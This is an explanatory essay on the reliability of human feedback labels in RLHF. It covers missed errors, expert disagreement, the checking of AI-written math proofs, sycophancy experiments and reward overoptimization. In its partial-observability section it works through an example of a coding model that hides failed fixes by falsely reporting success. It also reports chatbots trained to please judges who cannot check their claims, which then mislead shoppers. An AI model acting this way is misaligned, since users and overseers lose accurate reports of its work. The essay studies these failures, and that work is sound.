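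| Better-written answer | One rater | Five raters voting |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 100% | 100% |
| Neither | 60% | 68% |
| The wrong one | 20% | 6% |

As with other shared biases, voting makes the labels worse when the wrong answer is better written. Discussion among the raters would help much more, because there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five raters noticed the error and could show it to the others.

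A dataset's labels can be mostly correct even when raters miss most errors. If the better-written answer is correct in 90% of pairs, this rater gives the right label 92% of the time, even though she misses four errors in five. In the other 10% of pairs, where the better-written answer is wrong, her choices imply a score for the wrong answer about 1.4 points higher than for the correct one. So to judge how reliable labels on hard tasks are, we need to know how often raters notice errors.

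### What skilled people miss

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists designed to be hard to answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises its results. Highly skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% right, despite averaging more than 30 minutes per question with unrestricted web access. Guessing among the four options would have got 25%. People who had a PhD in the field or were working towards one got 65%, or 74% after allowing for problems they identified in retrospect.

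If people guessed at random whenever they didn't know, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the specialists about 53%. With that much knowledge, outsiders choosing between one right and one wrong answer would pick the right one 56% of the time, barely better than chance, and specialists would do so 77% of the time.

The conversion is rough, because a rater usually sees a worked solution, not just a list of options. She might learn enough from a good explanation to check the answer, or be misled by a bad one. The questions were also designed to be unusually hard, so results on them are weak evidence of how raters do on ordinary prompts. But models have improved a great deal on such questions since GPQA came out, when GPT-4 got 39% on the hardest subset. A rater without a science degree may now be judging answers from a model that gets these questions right far more often than she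 would.

Code should be easier to judge, since a rater can run it. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, compared ChatGPT's answers with the accepted human answers on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They checked 517 of ChatGPT's answers sentence by sentence and found incorrect information in 52%. Twelve programmers then judged 56 pairs, each with one ChatGPT answer and one human answer. All twelve tested code from at least one answer in their own programming software, and seven looked up unfamiliar terms and read documentation.

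Participants failed to identify the incorrect answers 39% of the time. They missed errors most easily when finding them meant running the code or reading long documentation. Seven participants said that clear, thorough explanations had made them believe a wrong answer.

The participants' preferences were better than this suggests. They chose the human answer 65% of the time and rated the human answers more correct on average. Of the ChatGPT answers they did prefer, 77% contained errors, but that figure represents only about 20 choices, and how surprising it is depends on how many of the ChatGPT answers in the test were wrong. Kabir and colleagues counted an answer as incorrect if any statement in it was wrong, so a programmer might sensibly have preferred an answer with a minor mistake.

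The version of ChatGPT they tested used GPT-3.5, so its error rate is out of date. But the participants' error rate may still apply, because better models don't make people better at spotting the mistakes that remain.

OpenAI found a similar weakness in the people who labelled its own training data. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and record what they had done. Other contractors then reviewed the code. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code, consult manuals or decline the task.

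Both CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to criticise code, and ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt caught many more of the bugs than the reviewers did. The contractors who inserted the bugs had tried to choose ones that an AI critic would miss in at least one of three attempts, which should have made the test harder for the models. McAleese and colleagues thought the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. The next most important reason, they thought, was that reviewers lacked knowledge of things like particular Python libraries, followed by some bugs being very hard to spot.

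They also said that some people could surely beat the models, but that these reviewers were representative of the contractors who worked on ChatGPT. That makes the result more relevant to judging labels than a test of the world's best programmers would be. It doesn't measure how often the same reviewers would choose the worse of two programs, since a reviewer who misses a bug may still prefer the better program for a different reason.

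### When the experts disagree

The specialists' advantage on GPQA is easy to measure because the questions have known answers, but in medicine the available standard is often another doctor's opinion.

In *MATRI* (2026), a study of an AI assistant for maternal health, experts scored 59 of the assistant's informational answers. Their agreement on correctness had a weighted kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed much less on how well the answers communicated (0.14). This partly supports the view that correctness is less a matter of taste than style is, but 0.45 is still only moderate agreement about whether a medical answer is right. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts who assessed AI-written emotional support agreed well on a criterion called Soothe (0.80) and poorly on one called Endorse (0.40).

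*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had two clinicians judge the same 50 answers to see whether the model had responded appropriately when it lacked information. One accepted 52% of the answers and the other 70%, so they disagreed on at least nine. Some of that disagreement may have been about how much risk is acceptable. A developer who pays one clinician to label each pair of answers will get labels that reflect her threshold for accepting an answer as well as her medical knowledge.

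Disagreement among experts also makes it easy to overstate how well a judge matches them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews studies that used language models to judge medical answers. In one, the model agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. If one expert approves an answer and two reject it, a judge that approves it counts as agreeing under the first measure but not the second.

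### Errors outside the rater's view

In all these tests, people could in principle have found the error in the material they had. In other cases, raters don't have the relevant facts. Researchers call this partial observability, and in Emmons's theory it is why raters can reward the appearance of success.

Suppose a coding model tries to fix bugs, and the rater sees only its final report. A working fix is worth 10 to the user. An honest report that the fix failed is worth 4, because the user can then get help. A failed fix that the model reports as a success is worth 0. The model fixes 60% of the bugs, admits failure on 25% and falsely reports success on 15%. So 80% of its reports of success are true, and a rater who knows this should score each of them 8 and each admission of failure 4.

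The model's work is worth an average of 7 per bug, and the rater's scores also average 7. But when the model fails to fix a bug, she gives it 8 for hiding the failure and 4 for admitting it. If training leads the model to hide every failure, her average score rises to 8 while the true average value of its work falls to 6.

The rater might learn that only 60% of the reports of success are true. She would then score them 6, which is still more than the 4 she gives to reports that admit failure. Better calibration reduces the reward for hiding a failure but doesn't eliminate it. The model also gets no extra reward for improvements that never appear in its report, so training doesn't encourage them.

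The remedy is to show raters more evidence, such as the full record of what the model did and the results of tests run by someone else. This wouldn't help raters who have all the evidence but can't understand it, as most people couldn't on a GPQA question.

### What time, expertise, tools and critiques gain

Someone who trusts human judgment could reply that these failures come from poor working conditions. Raters are often rushed, lack specialist knowledge, or have to search for errors by themselves. On this view, people can recognise a correct answer if they have enough time, knowledge and help.

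An experiment on summaries gives some support for this. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked raters to list the flaws in summaries of particular aspects of a text, such as a story's setting. Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the flaw they meant to hide. Raters had no time limit, and the researchers told them to take long enough to cover every possible criticism at least 90% of the time. They found the hidden flaw in 27% of cases when working alone and in 45% when they could consult eight criticisms from a language model.

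Assistance had little effect on the time raters took, so the gain didn't come from working much longer. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms made with assistance valid, compared with 73% of those made without it, so raters weren't just accepting whatever the model suggested. Evidently they could often recognise a flaw that they wouldn't have found themselves once a model had pointed it out. Saunders and colleagues make the same point about code, where confirming a bug is easier than finding one.

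Raters also gave ordinary answers lower scores when a model pointed out flaws. With this help, they found something to criticise in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without it, and their average score was 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

Even so, 45% is too low to make the labels reliable on difficult pairs. If raters otherwise choose by style, and style favours the wrong answer, the correct answer would win only 45% of the time, and a majority vote would usually be wrong. This case is pessimistic because the writers had tried to make these flaws hard to detect. Listing flaws is also a different task from choosing an answer. Saunders and colleagues first tried having raters compare answers, but found that task harder to work with.

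McAleese and colleagues came closer to auditing real labels. They ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When it reported a problem, they showed its criticism to another person, who agreed in 24% of cases that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. In a separate check without criticisms, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

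The 24% figure may overstate how many of the "flawless" ratings were wrong, because reviewers saw only the answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and these were probably worse than average. This selection may also explain part of the gap between 6% and 24%. Some reviewers may have believed a false criticism, since CriticGPT reported imaginary bugs much more often than people did. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT alone, but more than people working alone. Still, the audit shows that some of the training labels missed problems that another contractor considered serious after reading about them.

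Debate is another way to help a judge find errors. Two models argue for different answers, and the judge decides between them. Each side is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to assess objections, not think of them. Khan and colleagues (2024), cited by McAleese and colleagues, found that judges tended to be more accurate when the debating models were more persuasive. Khan and colleagues used QuALITY, the reading test on which RLHF made wrong answers more convincing. Persuasive writing may mislead judges less when the opposing model is equally persuasive.

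Much of this work on debate used short science fiction stories that the judges hadn't read, which McAleese and colleagues call a toy setting. The judges could presumably have understood the stories if they had read them, so success there doesn't show that a debate about a research-level proof would help someone who can't follow either side.

The results for time and tools are less clear, because none of these projects compared the same raters with and without them. Experienced programmers still missed many bugs when they had 50 minutes and could run code, and GPQA's outsiders still scored close to chance after half an hour on the web. Expertise made a large difference on GPQA. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching wrong answers, but with 12 participants they could easily have missed one.

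I think these results partly support the reply about working conditions. Raters missed flaws in summaries even though the text contained everything they needed, and assistance helped. The outsiders on GPQA, however, had time and web access but lacked years of study. A developer can hire specialists, which changes the conditions in a sense, but it replaces the rater's judgment with someone else's. If better conditions would have improved the labels, that is a reason to collect new ones, but it doesn't make the existing labels from unassisted raters more accurate.

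### What automatic checks can replace

For some tasks, developers can use a computer to check answers instead of asking a person which is correct. If a maths problem has a known answer, the computer compares the policy's final answer with it, and if a programming task has a set of tests, the computer runs them on the policy's code. The policy earns a reward only if its solution passes, however confident or neatly formatted the solution is. This avoids the problem of raters missing errors, provided the check covers the errors that matter.

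This works best for maths problems with a definite final answer and for code with thorough tests. Developers publish few details about how they train commercial models, so it is harder to say how much of that training now works this way. In 2025 Nvidia was still paying software engineers and people with science degrees to compare answers for HelpSteer3-Preference, so developers clearly hadn't abandoned human labels for technical work.

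A check also catches only the kinds of errors it tests for. Kabir and colleagues found that 98% of ChatGPT's code examples had valid syntax, but many had faulty logic or misused a library, so a reward for valid syntax would have been almost useless. Tests of what the program does would catch more errors, but someone has to decide what it should do. One Stack Overflow user asked why the file upload area on a web page wasn't working. ChatGPT suggested checking file paths and other irrelevant things, while the human answer identified a missing label in the page's code. Any test based on ChatGPT's misunderstanding would have checked the wrong thing.

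Mathematical proofs are harder to grade, because a wrong argument can lead to a true conclusion. In 2025, an experimental OpenAI model wrote proofs for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and three former medallists graded them. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who had said of using such proofs in training: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." OpenAI did not explain in detail how it had trained the model.

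Developers can work around the shortage of graders by having a model write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten open problems. It released Lean proofs with the results, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. A mathematician who trusts Lean then needs to check only that the formal statement matches the original problem, which is usually much less work than checking the whole proof.

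Most medical questions have no equivalent of Lean, a proof checker that provides an independent standard of correctness. Developers can use a language model as the judge, but that doesn't provide such a standard. *HealMed* (2026) compared a language model's scores with those of medical experts on 15 questions each in Thai, Chinese and Japanese. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for Thai, 0.56 for Chinese and 0.11 for Japanese. The four AI judges in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* were all more lenient than the stricter clinician.

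As of 2026, raters are least necessary where a computer can test the result. They are still needed for the many questions it can't test, such as whether medical advice is sound, whether an explanation would help the person who asked for it, whether code is easy to maintain, and whether the automatic test measures what the user wanted.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, organised into 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most of the results took an average of about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

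Checking the proofs will take much longer, and many run to more than 100 pages. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) predicts that mathematicians will probably need years to work out exactly what the model achieved. It reports that only 127 of the solved problems came with a formal check, or about 34% if we count one problem per group. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof. The two outlets may have counted different things or counted at different times. By either figure, most of the results depended on human checking.

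RLHF relies on answers being easier to judge than to produce. McAleese and colleagues describe this as typically true, and it probably is for a poem or a short program. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) uses the release to argue that it isn't always. A good example is a long proof that a model produces in hours and experts then study for years.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. All three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs. These 17 are about 2% of the 722 released, but that isn't an estimate of the error rate, because nobody had yet checked most of the others carefully. OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs might contain problems. It had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados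 por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) points out that this was not an endorsement of the proofs.

Readers' impressions were a poor substitute for checking. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes how a senior colleague of the writer tried to read a paper about one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about one of the high-profile results, called it "a serious hallucination". Neither reaction establishes that a proof is wrong. If the unreadable paper is correct, its style could easily lead a rater to choose a clear but flawed proof over it.

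Even people who know a model well can misjudge its proofs. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI attempted ten research-level problems in a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that answers to such problems are hard to verify without expert review. After expert feedback, OpenAI thought at least five of its attempts were probably correct, but Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one the company had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

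Lean proofs don't remove the need for human readers either. In September, OpenAI released one with its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Even a sound computer check could therefore leave open whether the paper's argument was correct.

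## Whether the answer people prefer is the one that helps them

Even a rater who catches every error can choose the less useful answer. Suppose a driver asks why her car won't start on cold mornings. One answer correctly explains how cold slows the chemical reaction in a battery. Another recommends replacing the battery if it is more than five years old. The second answer gets her to work if the battery is at fault, but wastes the price of a battery if the problem is the starter motor. A rater can't tell from the answers which part is at fault.

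The benefit of an answer is the difference between two outcomes:

benefit = value of what happens with the answer − value of what would have happened without it

Someone who rates an answer right after reading it hasn't seen what will happen if they use it, or what would happen if they didn't. A week later, they have seen what happened but still have to guess what would have happened otherwise. To find out how well people guess, researchers have to collect a judgment and measure an outcome in the same experiment.

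### What programmers liked and what saved them time

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, did this with 243 programmers, most of them computer science students. Participants had 35 minutes to solve as many short coding tasks as they could in a web editor that checked their solutions with hidden tests. Each person worked either alone or with one AI assistant, which either suggested code as they typed (autocomplete) or answered questions in a chat window. The assistants couldn't see the task descriptions.

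The researchers measured preference by how often participants accepted a suggestion, how often they copied code from a chat reply, and how helpful they rated the assistant at the end. Participants without an assistant averaged 400 seconds per task. The table shows how that time changed with three of the models.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness (out of 10) |
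|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

GPT-3.5 did best on every measure. But CodeLlama-34b, which saved about a minute per task, scored lower on all three preference measures than CodeLlama-7b, which saved no time. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance.

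That is a strong conclusion to draw from so few models, with roughly 25 to 35 people using each assistant. Chance could explain both CodeLlama-34b's time saving over no assistant and its lower acceptance rate compared with CodeLlama-7b. The firmest comparison is between the two chat versions. Participants were 22.8% faster with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%), yet they copied code from about the same share of replies. So the preference measure did not reflect a real difference in speed, which is a weaker finding than people preferring the assistant that slowed them down.

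Participants had understandable reasons for disliking CodeLlama-34b. Its chat version took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the others, and its autocomplete suggestions were often irrelevant or in the wrong programming language. A user notices delays and bad suggestions, but she can't tell that the assistant saved her a minute on a task, because she never does the same task with and without it.

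Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, so survival matched the time savings more closely than acceptance rates did. Participants accepted few of CodeLlama-34b's suggestions, though, so the ones they accepted may have been unusually good. Still, the result raises the possibility that people judge an answer more accurately once they have tried it.

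### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, test that possibility directly. They argue that a rating given on the spot depends on the rater's prediction of what will happen, and that the answer itself can change this prediction. Their argument comes down to two sums over possible states of the world, s, where U(s) is what the user's decision is worth to her in that state:

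rating on the spot = Σ b(s | answer) · U(s)

rating in hindsight = Σ P(s) · U(s)

Here b is what the user believes after reading the answer, and P is the actual probability. Suppose a television has a 20% chance of having the resolution a customer needs, and buying it is worth 1 to her if it does and −1 if it doesn't, so the purchase is worth −0.6 on average. A chatbot that makes her 95% sure the television has that resolution raises her estimate of the purchase's value to 0.9. It can't raise the hindsight rating this way, because what it says doesn't change the television's resolution. This theory concerns consequences that haven't happened yet, whereas Emmons's theory of partial observability concerns things the rater can't see during the interaction.

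To test the idea, Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop. A customer wants the cheapest product that has a particular feature, but only the chatbot can see the products' features. The customer's utility is 0 if they buy nothing, −1 if they buy an unsuitable product, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. In one example, the customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot knows that two models priced at $1,860 and $1,438 have it. Buying the cheaper one gives a utility of 1, and buying the other gives 0.77.

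A language model, rather than people, provided the training labels by playing the customer and choosing which of two shops' chatbots had given better service. One policy learned from choices made right after the conversation, and another from choices made after the simulated customer had learned something about the outcome. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7b this way with reinforcement learning, the first policy received nearly perfect ratings but had an average utility of −0.71. The second received lower ratings but had an average utility of 0.18.

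These numbers show what can happen when a policy learns from a simulated judge. Liang and colleagues compared that judge with people in ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each, and it chose the same shop as the majority every time. Ten scenarios is a small test, because a judge that matched the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten about once in 18 attempts.

The researchers then recruited 200 real people to shop with help from the Llama-3-8b chatbots trained earlier. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

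| Measure | Trained on immediate choices | Trained on choices made in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first ratings would think the chatbots were equally good. People who used the first chatbot were satisfied until they found out what they had bought. This is the clearest evidence here that the rating people give when they read an answer may not show whether it helped them. The study used real people judging answers to their own questions, although they were shopping for imaginary products and the study took only five minutes.

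However, the first chatbot had learned to please a judge who couldn't check its claims, so the result doesn't show how informative people's ratings would have been before that training. Liang and colleagues found that the second chatbot's users who gave higher ratings before the outcome also tended to get higher utility, but they found no significant correlation among the first chatbot's users. A customer's early rating may therefore be a reasonable guide to usefulness when most of what she reads is true.

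### When people know the outcome but not the alternative

Even a hindsight rating leaves out the second half of the benefit formula. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings tells her that only the $950 model has them, although a $770 model does too. She buys the $950 model. It has adjustable racks, so learning the outcome gives her no reason to complain, and she never finds out she could have saved $180.

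Experienced software developers can also misjudge how their own work would have gone without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers worked on real tasks from software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use the AI tools available from February to June 2025. Tasks took 19% longer when they could, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

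The developers thought that AI had made them faster. In a report on a later survey, METR (2026) says that they overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average, which implies that they thought it had cut the time by about a fifth. They had finished the work and knew how it had turned out, but they had not done the same tasks without AI. They had to guess how long that would have taken, and their guesses were badly wrong.

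The 19% slowdown is out of date as a measure of how AI affects programmers' speed. METR (2026) reports a follow-up that began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown. METR considers the estimates very weak evidence because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI, and these were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR thinks developers in early 2026 were probably getting more of a speedup than those in the first trial.

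A real speedup would bring people's impressions closer to the truth even if their judgment hadn't improved, and the follow-up doesn't settle whether it had. METR also never asked anyone to choose between two answers, so the first trial isn't direct evidence about comparison labels. It is relevant to a common remedy for bad labels, which is to ask users later whether an answer helped. Their replies can be wrong even when they are sincere and well informed about the result.

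A user's report can also be accurate but omit problems for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers continued to get more done, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains. A developer who rated her assistant highly might have been right about her own output while her colleagues spent longer checking it.

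### Advice that takes the user's side

Advice about personal conflicts also affects other people, and the user may never learn whether it was good. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such advice in three experiments with 2,405 people.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read a reply that either supported them or told them they were at fault. In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot supported only some of them.

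The table shows how much higher or lower the supported participants scored on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
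| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People liked the supportive replies more and were less inclined to apologise or make amends after reading them. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those told they were at fault apologised or admitted it, compared with 50% of those the reply had supported. People also didn't seem to recognise the support as flattery. In a preprint with almost the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants described the two kinds of adviser as objective or fair about equally often.

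Whether supported participants were worse off depends on whether they should have made amends. In the imagined conflicts, a crowd had at least judged that they should. In the real ones, no independent person had judged who was at fault, and the researchers had deliberately chosen ambiguous kinds of dispute. Cheng and colleagues had instructed the unsupportive chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. A participant who had behaved well would get worse advice from that chatbot than from the supportive one, and would be right to rate it lower.

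Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as support. So the experiments compare approval with disapproval and don't show how people would rate a thoughtful reply that weighed both sides. They also measured intentions, not whether anyone apologised or whether apologising helped. The imagined conflicts are therefore the better evidence that people give higher ratings to advice that others consider wrong. The real conflicts show that a reply people rate highly can change what they intend to do in their own lives.

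### Where liking an answer is most of the point

None of this gives us much reason to distrust preferences about tone, taste or following instructions. Someone who asks for a cheerful birthday message of under 50 words can see whether she got one. If she likes it and thinks her brother will too, we would learn little more from what happens later. The same goes for a request to make an email less stiff. In these cases the person's judgment is nearly the goal itself, so a label that records it accurately is about as valid as a label can be.

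Preference ratings can capture only part of an explanation's clarity. A reader is the best judge of whether it was easy to follow, but she can feel that she understands it and still fail to apply it. A developer who wants to know whether she can apply it would have to give her a problem to solve.

People using an answer may also judge its style better than people only reading it. Participants in Mozannar and colleagues' experiment complained that chat assistants explained too much, and some wanted only code unless they asked for more. Time spent reading was a drawback for them. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study, who were judging answers to other people's questions, often found thorough explanations persuasive, even when the answer was wrong.

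The user who wrote the prompt also knows what she needs, whereas OpenAI's raters could misjudge what a customer wanted. Even with more training or time, a paid rater wouldn't know how old the driver's battery is.

But a user may also want to hear that her business plan is sound or that her sister started the argument. If she gives a thumbs up to a reply that says so, the rating accurately records her satisfaction. Feedback of this kind was part of the dispute over a flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. A paid rater has less reason to want that reply and can be instructed to mark it down, but a rater who identifies with the user may still prefer it. The participants who only imagined a conflict favoured the supportive reply at least as much as those discussing their own, although the two groups read different replies.

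So neither users nor paid raters are the better judges in general. Users are probably better at judging whether an answer fits their situation, and paid raters at judging whether it flatters the user. None of these experiments had both groups judge the same answers and then tracked what happened to the users. An experiment that did would show whose labels predict usefulness, and for which kinds of request.

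### Separate scores for helpfulness and correctness

Developers can also ask raters to score helpfulness and correctness separately. Nvidia did this in two datasets that preceded HelpSteer3-Preference. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes 37,000 samples that raters scored for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity as well as overall helpfulness. The researchers wanted to record what made an answer helpful, so that a model wouldn't learn, for example, to write long but unhelpful answers.

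*HelpSteer2* (2024) gives the definitions its raters used to score answers from 0 to 4. An answer gets 4 for helpfulness if it fully matches the spirit of the request. To get 4 for correctness, it must contain no false or misleading information, leave out no necessary details and complete any task in the prompt.

If helpfulness and correctness scores rise and fall together, part of the reason is that their definitions overlap. An answer that does half of what the user asked loses points on both scales, even if every statement in it is true. Raters may also find correct answers more helpful, since a false answer to a factual question is usually less useful.

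Another possibility is that both scores mostly record one overall impression, which psychologists call the halo effect. Suppose a rater's general liking for an answer accounts for 80% of the variation in each score, and the remaining 20% reflects helpfulness in one score and correctness in the other. Even if those remainders are unrelated, the scores will have a correlation of 0.8. Hosking and colleagues found signs of this effect in crowdworkers, who marked irrelevant answers as containing more factual errors.

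Missed errors can also raise the correlation between correctness and helpfulness ratings. A rater who doesn't notice an invented citation in a well-written answer may give the answer 4 for correctness and 4 for helpfulness. If she had noticed the citation was invented, she might have given the answer 1 and 3. So a high correlation can come from raters who check facts carefully and value accuracy, or from raters who barely check facts.

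*HelpSteer2* could help to separate these explanations because it let raters record how confident they were in their correctness score, with one option for cases where they couldn't verify key information. If the two scores matched more closely when raters were unsure, that would suggest they were basing the correctness score on their general impression. The unsure cases might also involve different kinds of questions, so a researcher would need to compare similar prompts.

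Having different people rate helpfulness and correctness would keep one person's overall impression from affecting both scores, but it wouldn't remove biases the raters share, such as trust in a confident tone. For questions with known answers, a researcher could replace the raters' correctness scores with verified ones and recalculate the correlation with helpfulness. If the correlation fell sharply, the helpfulness scores were tracking what raters believed was correct much more closely than what was actually correct.

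## Whether optimization creates the error or enlarges one already in the labels

A developer with even a rough measure of true quality can learn something about a reward without auditing any labels, by selecting lightly for high reward and seeing whether quality goes up.

Suppose the reward and true quality of a model's answers to a prompt are jointly normal with correlation ρ. If we measure both in standard deviations from the average, an answer with a reward of 1 has an expected quality of ρ. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the answer with the highest reward out of 16 raises true quality by about 1.77ρ on average. This gain is 0.88 if ρ is 0.5 and zero if ρ is 0.

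The table gives the gain for other numbers of draws. The second column shows how often the reward ranks the better of two answers higher, which is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

| ρ | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.82 | 1.41 | 2.01 | 2.59 |

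A reward that never tracked quality produces no gain even under light optimization. Wu's reward model behaved this way after he flipped half its training labels. But even a weak link to quality produces a gain. If a reward ranks only 56% of pairs correctly, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 draws still raises quality by a third of a standard deviation. The developer therefore has to use the size of the gain to tell a good reward from one barely better than guessing, and random disagreement among raters can also reduce that gain.

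### Overoptimization when every label is right

In this calculation, quality keeps rising as n grows, although more and more slowly, so overoptimization needs a further explanation.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured overoptimization using a reward model as the standard of quality, because they needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people. This "gold model" was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers by always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers then trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

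To measure how far a policy had moved, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given prompt, it is a sum over all possible answers:

KL = Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the log ratio in the drift penalty. It is 0 if the policy hasn't changed. If a policy drops answers that made up half of its original probability and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for 16 draws and 5.9 for 1,000.

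With d as the square root of this divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the change in gold score from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. (This β is not the size of the drift penalty.) If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, or about 1,400 draws, where the gain is 1.25. Drawing more answers than that makes the chosen one worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted their results at up to 60,000.

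If a reward had no relationship to the gold score, α in the best-of-n formula would be 0 and the score would never rise. The formula for reinforcement learning is less informative about this because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it predicts some initial gain even from a useless reward. Gao and colleagues note that this formula probably doesn't hold near the starting point.

The experiment's labels contained no mistakes by the gold model's standard, but the gold score still fell under heavy optimization, so overoptimization doesn't require errors in the labels. The smaller reward models had learned to copy the gold model only imperfectly, and optimization led the policies to produce answers that those reward models scored incorrectly.

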